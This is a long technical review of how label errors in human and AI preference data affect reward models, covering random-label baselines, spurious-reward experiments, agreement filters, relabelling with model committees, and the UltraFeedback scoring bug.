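Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as the others, because about two effective votes can't yield a third independent one. These gains suggest the argument is too strong. The effective number describes the precision of a simple average, and a method that identifies what the judges' errors have in common can do better than one. However, a second version of CARE did worse than majority vote on three of these five datasets. Nobody has shown that either version would help the stronger judges on Kohli's panel.

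CARE also has to identify which hidden factor represents quality. By default, one of its rules picks the factor that explains most of what the judges' scores have in common. If those scores depend more on length than on quality, the rule will pick length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items when this is a risk. That would correct a bias found only in AI judges. But if people also prefer longer responses, length would still count as quality, both in the human-rated items and in datasets labelled by people.

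Medical statisticians face the same problem when they compare diagnostic tests without knowing who has the disease. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two reasons why tests may fail on the same patients: they measure the same substance, or they all miss mild cases. Similarly, raters may follow the same guidelines or all miss subtle errors.

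Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, simulated five tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and analysed the results with one model that assumes independence and two that don't. In the worst case, with 250 people, 8% of them infected and no reference answers, estimates of the share of infected people that a test detects were off by an average of up to 40 percentage points. A model's fit to the data gave little indication of whether it was the right model. Reference answers for 20% of the people reduced the error to 10 points or less. Using the wrong model did much less harm than having no reference answers. Estimates were also better when 40% of people were infected, which suggests that developers will have the most trouble when conflict pairs are rare.

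Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found that a model that allowed for dependence between tests did much better than one that didn't, if the researchers specified which tests were related. When the related tests had to be identified from the data, the calculation often failed to converge in complex cases. A developer with a limited budget would probably gain more from reference answers for a fifth of the sample than from a more elaborate model.

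### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Prelec and colleagues asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. They proposed having each person also predict how many others would give each answer, and then choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

To see why this can work, suppose 60% of people say yes if Philadelphia is not the capital, and 90% would say yes if it were. People know these two rates but not which case is real, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. The actual figure is 60%, lower than predicted, so "no" is surprisingly popular and also correct. In the experiment, people who said yes expected almost everyone to agree, while people who said no expected to be in the minority.

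The rule can apply even when most people are wrong. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, require only that an answer gets more votes when it is right than when it is wrong, which is the same as a positive Youden's J. In their example, 80% of people choose A when A is right, and 70% choose A when B is right. A 70% vote for A is therefore evidence for B, but nobody could know this without some idea of how people would vote if A were right.

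The confident-tone example meets this condition. Suppose the raters know that the confident response gets 92% of votes when it is better and 62% when it is worse, and that a fifth of pairs are conflict pairs. If they reason correctly, they predict on average that 83% of raters will choose the confident response in a conflict pair. Only 62% do, so the rule correctly picks the other response. In an ordinary pair, they predict 87% on average and 92% choose it, so the rule correctly picks the confident response.

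Those results assume a very large panel. With fewer raters, the vote shares vary by chance:

| Raters per pair | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 78% |
| 9 | 84% | 87% |
| 25 | 82% | 90% |

With three raters, a single vote for the less confident response overturns the majority, and on ordinary pairs that vote is usually a mistake. The rule therefore works poorly on datasets with only a few labels per pair, and with one label per pair it can't correct anything.

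Prelec and colleagues found that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote across 490 questions. The reduction was 48% for questions about state capitals but only 14% for general-knowledge questions answered by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. On most of those general-knowledge questions, the workers' average prediction was close to an even split, which gave the rule little information to use. Of the study's participants, these workers probably most resemble the people who label preference data, but none of the questions involved comparing AI responses.

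Some developers ask raters to rank several responses instead of comparing two. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), Hosseini, Shah and colleagues note that applying the surprisingly popular rule directly to rankings would require too many predictions from each person, but they found that even a few improved on ordinary voting. According to *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024), researchers did not yet fully understand when this method recovers the true ranking or how many votes it needs.

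The rule also depends on a minority who know the right answer and realise that others don't. On the bad pairs in Population B, about 95% of raters choose the wrong response, so the rule could correct the label only if raters predicted an even larger majority for that response. If a response cites an invented court case and nobody looks it up, no rater expects to be outvoted, and the rule picks the same response as the majority.

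## Random-label baselines: how to build and read them

A reward model that agrees with 70% of new labels has evidently learned something, but the figure alone doesn't show what. To find out, a developer can repeat the whole procedure with less informative labels and compare the agreement rates. If a reward model trained on labels assigned by coin flip also reaches 70%, something is wrong with the test. If a rule based only on length reaches 68%, the raters' other reasons have added almost nothing.

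Random-label baselines come from permutation tests. In *The Design of Experiments* (1935), Ronald Fisher described a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. She tastes eight cups, four of each kind, and tries to pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so someone who can't taste the difference has a 1 in 70 chance of picking the right ones. The test only compares the real result with the results of every possible relabelling, so it doesn't require a theory of how taste works.

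In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave 50,000 small photographs random labels, and standard neural networks learned to reproduce all of the labels but did no better than guessing on new photographs. A reward model can also memorise its training pairs, so high accuracy on those pairs is not evidence that the labels contain a pattern. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) found that reward models mostly memorise easy pairs with a wide score gap, and that they pick up shortcuts specific to a dataset, such as which language model wrote a response. Developers should therefore test every baseline on new pairs, and preferably on a second dataset.

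### Changing the labels

For a coin-flip baseline, the developer keeps every training prompt and both responses but picks the winner at random. The test labels and the rest of the procedure stay the same, including the rule for choosing the final version of the model. If the coin-flip model scores well above 50%, something other than the training labels must be responsible. For example, the developer may have saved many versions during training and kept the one with the best test score.

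Even a reward model that has learned only to prefer long responses will usually beat coin flips. Shuffling labels within groups is a harder test. The developer records each label as "the longer response won" or "the shorter response won", sorts the pairs into groups with similar topics and similar differences in length, and shuffles the labels within each group. The longer response still wins equally often in each group, but nothing else about a pair predicts its label. The groups must contain many pairs, since shuffling a group of one changes nothing. Recording labels as "left" and "right" would not work, because if the responses appear in random positions, shuffling those labels is practically the same as flipping coins.

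In the confident-tone example, raters pick the more confident response in 86% of all pairs. If the developer shuffles the labels "more confident" and "less confident" among the pairs, a reward model trained on them can learn only that raters usually prefer the more confident response. It ranks that response first in every pair and matches 86% of new labels. The reward model trained on the real labels does the same, because raters' preference for confidence outweighs quality in every conflict pair. The real labels therefore add nothing to the model's rankings beyond what it could learn from the shuffled ones, even though 86% looks like a large improvement over a coin-flip baseline of 50%. This doesn't prove that raters are wrong to value confidence.

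Inverting every label should reverse the reward model's scores, because the Bradley-Terry loss treats the two responses alike. If the original reward model agrees with 70% of new labels, the one trained on inverted labels should agree with about 30%. A result of 45% would mean that the labels are not the only influence on the scores. The developer can also look for pairs that both reward models rank in the same order, since the labels did not determine the ranking of those pairs.

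A policy trained on an inverted reward should get worse, as it did in the checker experiments when J was negative. Gupta and Joshi report a similar result for AI judges that grade responses against a list of criteria. Negating the criteria cut the trained policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, whereas leaving some criteria out reduced it only gradually.

### Hiding part of the input

The developer can also keep the labels and hide the prompts. A reward model given only the two responses can still score them on fluency, politeness and formatting, but not on whether they answer the question. If hiding the prompts lowers accuracy only slightly, the reward model was relying mainly on general style.

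Some older reward models probably relied on it heavily. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the researchers tested reward models on pairs of similar prompts, such as what RAM and ROM stand for, with the right response to each. Models based on LLaMA 7B picked the right response to a given prompt 53.6% of the time and the right prompt for a given response 49.4% of the time. Three of the researchers, voting on 100 examples, were right more than 80% of the time on both tasks. The researchers did not train a reward model without prompts, but these results suggest that one would have done about as well when prompts differ only in a detail.

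In *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), the researchers cut off the ends of the responses instead. They trained reward models from Google's Gemma 2B on Skywork's preference data and tested them on RewardBench:

| Share of each training response kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 75.85% |
| 50% | 75.88% |
| 40% | 76.35% |
| 25% | 69.92% |

With another dataset, keeping only the first half of each response raised accuracy from 65.96% to 72.16%. The opening is often enough to tell which response is better, such as when one refuses a harmless request. But a reward model trained on openings can't learn from a mistake in the last paragraph, and the results give little sign that models trained on full responses learned much from the later parts either.

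A length-only baseline needs no training because it always picks the longer response. In the open datasets where the chosen response is longer 56% to 63% of the time, that is also the baseline's accuracy. The fairest comparison uses the pairs where the reward model and the baseline disagree. If they disagree on 200 test pairs and the reward model matches the label on 120 of them, it has learned something besides length. If it matches only about 100, its overall accuracy is no better than the baseline's. A good result on the original dataset may not carry over to others, since *What do Reward Models Memorize?* found that reward models rely too much on length and similar cues on unfamiliar pairs.

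### Why coin flips do not produce a random scorer

A reward model trained on coin flips still produces scores that depend on the text, unlike a program that scores responses at random. It starts from a pretrained language model that already represents a response's length, formatting and style, and it gives similar responses similar scores. Any slight tendency it had before training, or picked up by chance from the random labels, therefore affects many pairs at once, and even a tiny difference in score is enough to rank a pair.

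Wu found such a tendency in reward models trained with half of the labels swapped, which is equivalent to labeling by coin flip. A reward model trained on unswapped labels ranked 39% of test pairs correctly and with high confidence. With half of the labels swapped, that share fell to almost zero, but scores still correlated with length. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the responses, was 0.39, higher than at any lower swap rate.

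Wu compares this rank correlation of 0.39 with a correlation of 0.16 for the unswapped labels, but the 0.16 is an ordinary correlation, which also depends on the sizes of the scores. With half the labels swapped, the ordinary correlation was 0.15, so by that measure the link with length hardly changed. The rank correlation did rise, though not necessarily from 0.16, and it is more relevant to how a reward model orders responses.

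The tendency also seems to have been similar across runs. The reward models trained on half-swapped labels ranked about 56% of test pairs in the same order as the one trained on unswapped labels, and this figure varied by only about 1.5 percentage points between runs. Unrelated models would agree on 50%. Chance patterns in the labels would have pushed the models in different directions in different runs, so the pretrained model or the training procedure is a more likely cause. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that reward models slightly favour responses written by the language model they were built from, whichever preference data they were trained on, so coin-flip labels would not remove that preference.

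A single random-label run can be misleading, as *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shows. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, trained entirely on random labels, scored 53.2% on RewardBench and 45.2% on RM-Bench. The paper takes this as confirmation that the model learned essentially nothing, but its accuracy in RewardBench's four categories ranged from 44.1% to 66.8%. Pairs in the same category often come from the same source, so a preference for one style can raise or lower accuracy on most of them together.

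Developers need to train several reward models on coin-flip labels and should report every category separately. Each run should have new random labels and a new training seed, which fixes the order of the pairs and other random choices. If the coin-flip runs score between 45% and 67% in some category, a score of 60% there from a model trained on real labels is no evidence that those labels are good.

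### Baselines for the policy

A reward model can pass all of these tests and still be useless for improving a policy, so the policy needs separate baselines. For best-of-N, the natural baseline is a random choice among the N responses. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) calculates it without sampling, by averaging the judge's scores for all eight candidates. If a judge gives four candidates scores of 2, 4, 5 and 9, a random choice scores 5 on average, and a reward model that picks the best candidate scores 9, which is 4 above the baseline.

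Choosing responses with a reward model trained on coin-flip labels is a different baseline, because that model may favour long responses. If the judge also favours them, the model will seem to improve the policy.

For reinforcement learning, the developer can reward each response with a 1 or a 0 at random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 49.4% by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only incorrect answers raised it by 24.1.

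The gains did not generalise well. Llama and OLMo models improved little or became worse with random rewards. On AIME 2025, which took place after these models' training data was collected, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained at most 4.5 points from any reward not based on the true answers.

Much of the improvement came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Shao and colleagues also got a 15-point improvement without training, by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

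### Competing explanations for random rewards

The explanation that gives training the least credit is that the starting score was measured too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the results in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardised evaluations of the same models. Most of the papers understated the models' scores before training, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the original did when tested properly. If so, better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction would have achieved the same gains. This explanation fits the 15-point improvement from a single sentence, but it doesn't explain why random rewards would push a model towards better habits.

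Shao and colleagues, in the February 2026 revision of their paper, attribute the push to clipping. A response's credit is its reward relative to the average for the same prompt, so random rewards give zero credit on average. But clipping stops the training method from rewarding an increase in a token's probability beyond 20% of its old value. A token with a probability of 80% can therefore gain up to 16 percentage points in one round, while a token with a probability of 1% can gain only 0.2. This favours whatever the model already tends to write. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a newsletter post by one of the paper's co-authors, adds that this improves accuracy only if the model's usual habits are good.

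In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject this explanation. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and they calculate that its contribution to an update is at most about a seventeenth as large as the rest of the update. That calculation is not decisive, because clipping pushes in one direction while the rest averages out over many updates. The accumulated effect of a steady push a seventeenth the size of the random steps would match theirs after about 17², or 289, updates, and the original training lasted 300 steps.

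Their experiments are better evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% without clipping before its training became unstable. Shao and colleagues had also seen runs without clipping improve or get worse by chance, so the two groups disagree mainly about whether clipping makes improvement reliable.

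Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because most of their responses are already correct. If c of G responses to a prompt are correct, random rewards cost the correct ones an average of

c(G − c) / G

units of credit. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 if half of them are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But this expression is also the total credit that a perfect reward would give the correct responses, so random rewards leave them with zero on average. The formula can explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

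Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that random and incorrect rewards help Qwen models recall memorised answers. As evidence of memorisation, Gupta and Joshi cite the finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Yan and colleagues found that training with incorrect rewards made the answers to these problems more predictable to the model, even as the full text became less predictable. They could strengthen or weaken the effect by adjusting specific parts of the network. On a newer benchmark that the model had not memorised, accuracy rose only slightly.

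Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, saw gains on synthetic arithmetic problems. They trained two versions of OLMo 2 on the same saved responses with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of the model's main training and the other from slightly later, after it had started on a more selective mix of data. When the later version had written the responses, it gained 13.7 percentage points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Response quality was identical, so Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for the difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that random updates help a model use abilities it has already acquired.

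The prompt also affected the results. Thirty-two training runs used random tokens in place of the questions. One run rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but no run exceeded 23% without that instruction.

These best runs are poor baselines, however. In one condition, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was 4.5 points. Picking the best run uses the correct answers, so the result no longer shows what random rewards achieve by themselves. The average and the spread across runs are more informative.

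Several of these explanations may be partly right, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Whichever are right, if random rewards add 21.4 points and correct ones add 29.1, a developer can justify crediting only 7.7 points to the information in the rewards. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting random-reward results for more than one model family, on benchmarks newer than the models.

A developer who works with preference labels should run two random-label baselines. In one, the reward for each response is a new coin flip, so the policy can't learn what earns a reward. In the other, the rewards come from a reward model trained on coin-flip labels. The policy can learn that model's accidental preferences, and may start to write longer responses. The difference between the two baselines shows how much of a change in style comes from those preferences.

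### How many pairs and how many runs

Even a perfectly random scorer will rarely be right on exactly half of the test pairs. With n independent pairs, its accuracy will fall within this band 95% of the time:

50% ± 1.96 · √(0.25 / n)

With 1,000 pairs, the band runs from 46.9% to 53.1%. With 200, it runs from 43.1% to 56.9%.

To find out whether labels are worse than chance on some group of pairs, a developer needs enough reference answers for a real deficit to stand out. If the true label accuracy is p, the number of pairs that gives an 80% chance of detecting it is

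n = [(1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))) / (0.5 − p)]²

| True label accuracy | Pairs with reference answers |
|---|---|
| 30% | 47 |
| 40% | 194 |
| 45% | 783 |
| 48% | about 4,900 |

These pairs must all come from the group in question. If conflict pairs make up a tenth of the data, a random sample needs about 1,940 pairs to include 194 of them. The developer can use a smaller sample by choosing mostly pairs with a large difference in the suspected feature, such as length.

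The formulas assume independent labels, but one rater's labels tend to be good or bad together. The developer can correct for this in the same way as for the effective number of raters, by dividing the number of labels by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is now the number of labels from each rater and ρ is the error correlation between them. If 20 raters label 50 pairs each and ρ is 0.05, the divisor is 3.45. The 1,000 labels are then equivalent to about 290 independent ones, and the band widens to between 44.2% and 55.8%. If 100 raters label ten pairs each, the band is 46.3% to 53.7%.

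Checking many groups makes false alarms more likely. If a developer checks 20 groups whose labels are all coin flips, there is a 64% chance that at least one falls outside its 95% band. A suspicious group therefore needs a second check on new pairs.

None of these bands covers variation between training runs. The coin-flip model that scored 66.8% in one RewardBench category wasn't just lucky with the test pairs, since a new sample of the same kind of pairs would probably have given a similar result. To allow for this, the developer can compare the real reward model with m coin-flip models. If b of them do at least as well, the estimated probability of such a result from uninformative labels is

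(b + 1) / (m + 1)

The lowest p-value that ranking can give is 5% with 19 coin-flip runs and 17% with five. Five runs can therefore reveal a large accidental preference, but ranking alone can't establish significance with so few.

### What held-out labels cannot reveal

Labels that are worse than chance can still do well in all of these comparisons, because new labels from the same raters contain the same errors. In Population A, all raters are right on the same 40% of pairs, the easy ones, and four raters in ten are right on each of the difficult pairs that remain. If the wrong responses in the difficult pairs share a feature, a reward model that learns which response most raters prefer will rank the easy pairs correctly and all the difficult ones incorrectly.

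| Training labels | Agreement with new labels from the same raters | Agreement with reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' labels | 76% | 40% |
| Reference answers | 64% | 100% |
| Coin flips, averaged over many runs | about 50% | about 50% |
| Inverted raters' labels | 24% | 60% |

The first figure in the table, 76%, is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6, since six raters in ten share the reward model's mistake on each difficult pair. On 1,000 new labels, this is far outside the band around chance. It is also 12 points higher than the perfect reward model's score, so a developer who chose between the two models by held-out labels would pick the wrong one. Measured against the reference answers, the raters' labels produced a worse reward model than coin flips would have, and even the inverted labels would have produced a better one.

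If six raters in ten, instead of four, were right on each difficult pair, the reward model would agree with every reference answer. The raters' own labels would still give the same results, just as they would give the same agreement statistics.

An overall check of the labels isn't enough either. In a random sample of 323 pairs from Population A, single labels would be about 64% accurate, which seems acceptable, but they would be only about 40% accurate on the roughly 194 difficult pairs in the sample. The developer has to check the difficult pairs separately and can't use the raters' mistakes to identify them, because pairs selected for being mislabelled will show very low accuracy even if the labels are coin flips. Conflict pairs are a safe choice, provided the developer picks the feature, such as length, in advance. Coin flips would be right on half of those pairs, so accuracy clearly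 below 50% means that raters favour the wrong response.

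## Trials of screening: filtering and relabelling preference data

A developer who suspects that some labels are wrong can drop raters, drop pairs or change the labels. Researchers have tried all three, often on HH-RLHF, and most report a better model. However, another AI model with similar preferences often judges the improvement, and few trials measure what happened to conflict pairs.

### Removing inconsistent raters

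Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to nearly the same request in different technical terms. To measure inconsistency, they sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm. They divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance in random sets of that person's ratings, then split the raters at the median.

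The more consistent half of raters gave average harm ratings 13.19 points higher than the other half. The paper's abstract presents this difference as the effect of filtering, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points. The published figure of 18.6% of prompts with a changed verdict is also hard to reproduce. In simulated panels of five, using only consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms (11%), and using only inconsistent raters changed it on 11 prompts. The published figure may combine the two counts, which would give 18.7%.

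The prompts have no reference answers, so nobody knows whether the new verdicts are better. The measure also penalises raters who distinguish mild prompts from severe ones within a theme, so the filter may simply favour strict raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model, and acknowledge that a rater can apply the wrong criterion consistently. For example, a rater who always picks the longer response would pass any test of consistency.

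### Dropping or flipping pairs with low score gaps

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different order. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged this gap across the models. The average gap was negative for about 25% of pairs, even though the models had been trained on those labels. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest gaps.

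They then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. The two tenths with the lowest gaps produced models that did worse than guessing on the validation set, and flipping the labels in those tenths made them useful. The next two tenths produced models with about 50% accuracy. When they flipped the labels in the lowest tenth of the full dataset and trained a policy, GPT-4 judged its responses more harmless than those of the ordinary policy 66% of the time and less harmless 10% of the time. On helpfulness, each policy won 20% of comparisons and the rest were ties.

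This method can make a shared bias worse. In the confident-tone example, the reward model gives a gap of −2.5 to wrong labels on ordinary pairs, which make up 6% of the data. The next lowest gap, −0.5, belongs to the correct labels on conflict pairs, another 8%. The effect of flipping therefore depends on where the developer stops:

| Labels flipped, lowest gaps first | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Accuracy on conflict pairs | Overall |
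|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 38% | 81% |
| 6% | 100% | 38% | 88% |
| 10% | 100% | 18% | 84% |
| All with a negative gap (14%) | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Dropping the pairs with negative gaps instead of flipping them would also leave no correct labels on conflict pairs. The developer would have trouble telling when to stop flipping, because every flip raises the reward model's agreement with the labels, whether or not the flip was right.

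*DT2IT-MRM* (2026) repeats this kind of filtering to train reward models that can also judge images. It flips the labels on half of the pairs with negative gaps, keeps only pairs on which the reward model agrees with the label, and trains again on the result. Several models also vote on labels. The agreement filter removes every label that contradicts the reward model, even where the reward model is biased, so any correction has to come from the other models.

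### Comparing labels with a committee

Reward models trained on other data are less likely to have learned a dataset's errors. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao et al., 2024) compared the labels in HH-RLHF with the choices of eight high-scoring reward models. All eight agreed with 37.1% of the labels, four to seven with 37.2%, one to three with 18.7%, and none with 7.1%. In one pair whose label no model agreed with, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The response labelled as better suggests asking the dog, while the other recommends a bed and toys.

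Three people then judged 40 pairs from each group and could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. They chose the originally rejected response more often as fewer reward models agreed with the label. This is the best evidence that the committee of reward models can be used to find real mistakes. Among the pairs where all eight reward models and most of the people disagreed with the label, the researchers attributed 64% to plain mislabelling. The others involved taste, different criteria or two bad responses.

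Based on these findings, Yeh and colleagues flipped the labels that all eight models disagreed with. They also removed harmlessness pairs on which only one to three models agreed with the label, because both responses were often bad. Their percentages imply that this removed about 8% of the dataset. They then trained Llama 3 8B on the cleaned data with DPO. On 77 of 100 prompts, GPT-4o judged this model's responses at least as good as those of a model trained on the original data.

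They also report that the model trained on original data predicted 72% of its test labels and the model trained on cleaned data predicted 83%, but the two models had different test sets. If the original model matched the committee's prediction wherever all eight members contradicted the label, and predicted 40% of the labels on the pairs that the cleaning removed, it would score 83% on the cleaned test set without retraining.

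GPT-4 can also do the relabelling directly. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had it compare the responses in each HH-RLHF pair four times. In the training set, it disagreed with the original label on 20,938 pairs (27%) and agreed on 51,714. They removed another 3,604 pairs, mostly because GPT-4's four answers split evenly, but also because some responses were empty, identical or toxic. After DPO on the cleaned data, one policy's average score from the Starling-34B reward model rose from −10.1 to −9.4, and another's rose from −9.3 to −9.0.

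The judges in these trials were not independent of the cleaning. Starling was trained on Nectar, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and Yeh and colleagues say that reward models like those on their committee typically learn from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 also labelled. GPT-4 or a closely related model then judged the results. If GPT-4 favours long or well-formatted answers, the cleaning could pass that bias on to the policy, and the judge would count it as an improvement.

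Yeh and colleagues reply that a committee reduces the biases of individual models, though they accept that its judgments may differ from true human preferences. But a committee keeps the biases that its members share, and AI judges share many errors. Yeh and colleagues also suggest a safer use of the committee, in which people recheck the labels that all the models oppose.

The ten reward models reject 25% of HH-RLHF labels, a majority of the committee rejects 26% and GPT-4 rejects 27%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* puts the noise in HH-RLHF higher, at 39%. Even if a quarter of the labels are wrong, the three methods could be rejecting different pairs.

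### Keeping pairs on which raters agree

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets use several human raters per pair and filter by agreement. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five people scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option to score zero. The researchers kept the three most similar scores for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where these differed by more than two points. They also excluded the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the first filter and 0.878 after the second.

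Most of that increase would happen even if the raters ignored the responses. If three raters chose scores at random, 28% of pairs would pass the first filter. On those pairs, their weighted kappa would be 0.83, rising to 0.86 after the second filter. With five raters, the first filter never rejects a pair, because at least three scores must be on the same side of zero and therefore within two points of each other. The original 0.489 is much better evidence about the raters than either of the later figures.

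Agreement filters can raise or lower label accuracy. Suppose a developer has three raters per pair and keeps only unanimous pairs, which leaves 57% of pairs in both Population A and Population B. In A, the accuracy of the majority label rises from 61% to 77%, because the filter removes many of the difficult pairs where raters split 60 to 40. In B, accuracy falls from 71% to 69%, because nearly all raters are wrong on the bad pairs. Most of those pairs therefore pass the filter, and their share of the data rises from 20% to 30%.

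The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is much larger and has better-qualified raters. It contains 40,476 pairs rated by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Raters of programming answers needed work experience in software, and raters of science answers needed a relevant degree. The instructions encouraged all raters to check facts online but forbade them to use language models. These measures can prevent shared errors that agreement filters miss, such as when no rater looks up an invented court case.

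A reward model initialised from Llama 3.3 70B and trained on this data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, about 10 points above the previous best result that the paper cites. This is stronger evidence than a high kappa, because RM-Bench has reference answers and many conflict pairs. But the prompts, raters, number of pairs and starting model may all have contributed to the score, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the agreement filter.

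### Disagreement that is not error

The HelpSteer researchers drop disputed pairs because the task may be too subjective or some raters may have missed something important. *Diverging Preferences* examined such disputes using the individual labels. Raters' preferences conflicted in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in another dataset, MultiPref, excluding pairs where every preference was slight. The paper classified samples of these disputes by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length contributed to 44% of the sampled disputes in HelpSteer2 and 38% in MultiPref, while errors in a response contributed to only 24% and 14%.

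Dropping disputed pairs removes many legitimate differences of opinion. If a third of people want short answers, the reward model learns only from pairs where the other two-thirds happened to prevail or everyone agreed, and the filtered data contains no sign of the minority. Majority labels also hide disagreement, and reward models trained on them predicted preferences with about as much confidence on disputed pairs as on pairs where people agreed.

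*Diverging Preferences* proposes keeping every rater's label and training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each response. This raised the model's area under the ROC curve for identifying disputed pairs by 0.16 (guessing scores 0.5). The method would not correct an error that nearly all raters share, because their scores would cluster around the wrong answer.

### The UltraFeedback scoring bug

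Some errors enter the data after the rater has finished. GPT-4 critiqued each response in UltraFeedback and gave the response an overall score from 1 to 10. In late 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, read some of the highest-scoring responses. It found that some responses with a score of 10 had critiques describing them as very poor, because a processing error had turned scores of 1 into 10.

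An affected response outscored almost any other response, so nearly every label that relied on its score was wrong. But these responses were a small part of the dataset, and the errors did not show up in overall metrics. Hugging Face had already trained Zephyr, a chatbot model, on preference pairs built from the scores, and Zephyr did well on benchmarks.

A second rater would not have revealed the bug, since the ratings were sound. A score-gap filter might have revealed it, because reward models learned from the rest of the data that such responses were bad. Argilla found the bug by reading examples, and replaced the overall score with an average of GPT-4's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness.

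### Correcting labels with a small trusted set

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use trusted labels for 5% of the data to estimate how likely each of the other labels is to be wrong. They note that these probabilities generally can't be determined from the noisy labels alone. Their method applies to single responses marked good or bad. For each response x, a small network estimates μ(x), the chance that raters mark it bad if it is good, and ν(x), the chance that they mark it good if it is bad. With r equal to 1 for a good mark and 0 for a bad one, the corrected label is

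(r − ν(x)) / (1 − μ(x) − ν(x))

The network learns to make the corrected labels resemble the trusted ones on similar responses. The reward model then trains with Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss, but with error rates that differ between responses.

Pan and colleagues tested this on three datasets after adding errors. On HelpSteer, ordinary training gave an R² of −0.19, meaning the reward model's predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Assuming one error rate for all responses raised R² to 0.10, and estimating separate rates raised it to 0.34. A policy trained with a corrected reward model also became safer, with its score on the HarmBench safety test rising from 0.665 to 0.794. The strongest rival method scored 0.749.

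The simulated errors depended on the score a response received from a model trained on clean labels, not on a distracting feature such as length. The theory also requires μ(x) + ν(x) to be below 1 for every response, which is equivalent to a positive Youden's J. It therefore excludes responses on which raters are worse than chance. A random 5% sample may also contain too few conflict pairs to reveal a shared bias.

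### Screening 20,000 pairs

Suppose a developer has 20,000 preference pairs. Fifty raters from two vendors labelled 400 pairs each, with one label per pair. The developer wants to know whether to train on the labels, replace some of them or discard some pairs. The figures below are invented but consistent with each other.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. Here, 5% is 20 repeats per rater, which is too few to judge individuals. Someone who guesses will make the same choice again on about 10 of the 20, and someone as consistent as the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* will do so on about 14. The repeats are more useful for estimating the consistency of the whole group.

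To find careless individuals, the developer also gives everyone 20 pairs in which one response is obviously worse and requires 17 correct answers. A rater who guesses has about a 1 in 800 chance of passing, and one who is right 95% of the time has a 98% chance. Two raters fail, and others relabel their 800 pairs. The checks add 10% to the number of labels. They catch raters who guess or misread the scale, but raters who share a preference for long answers will pass.

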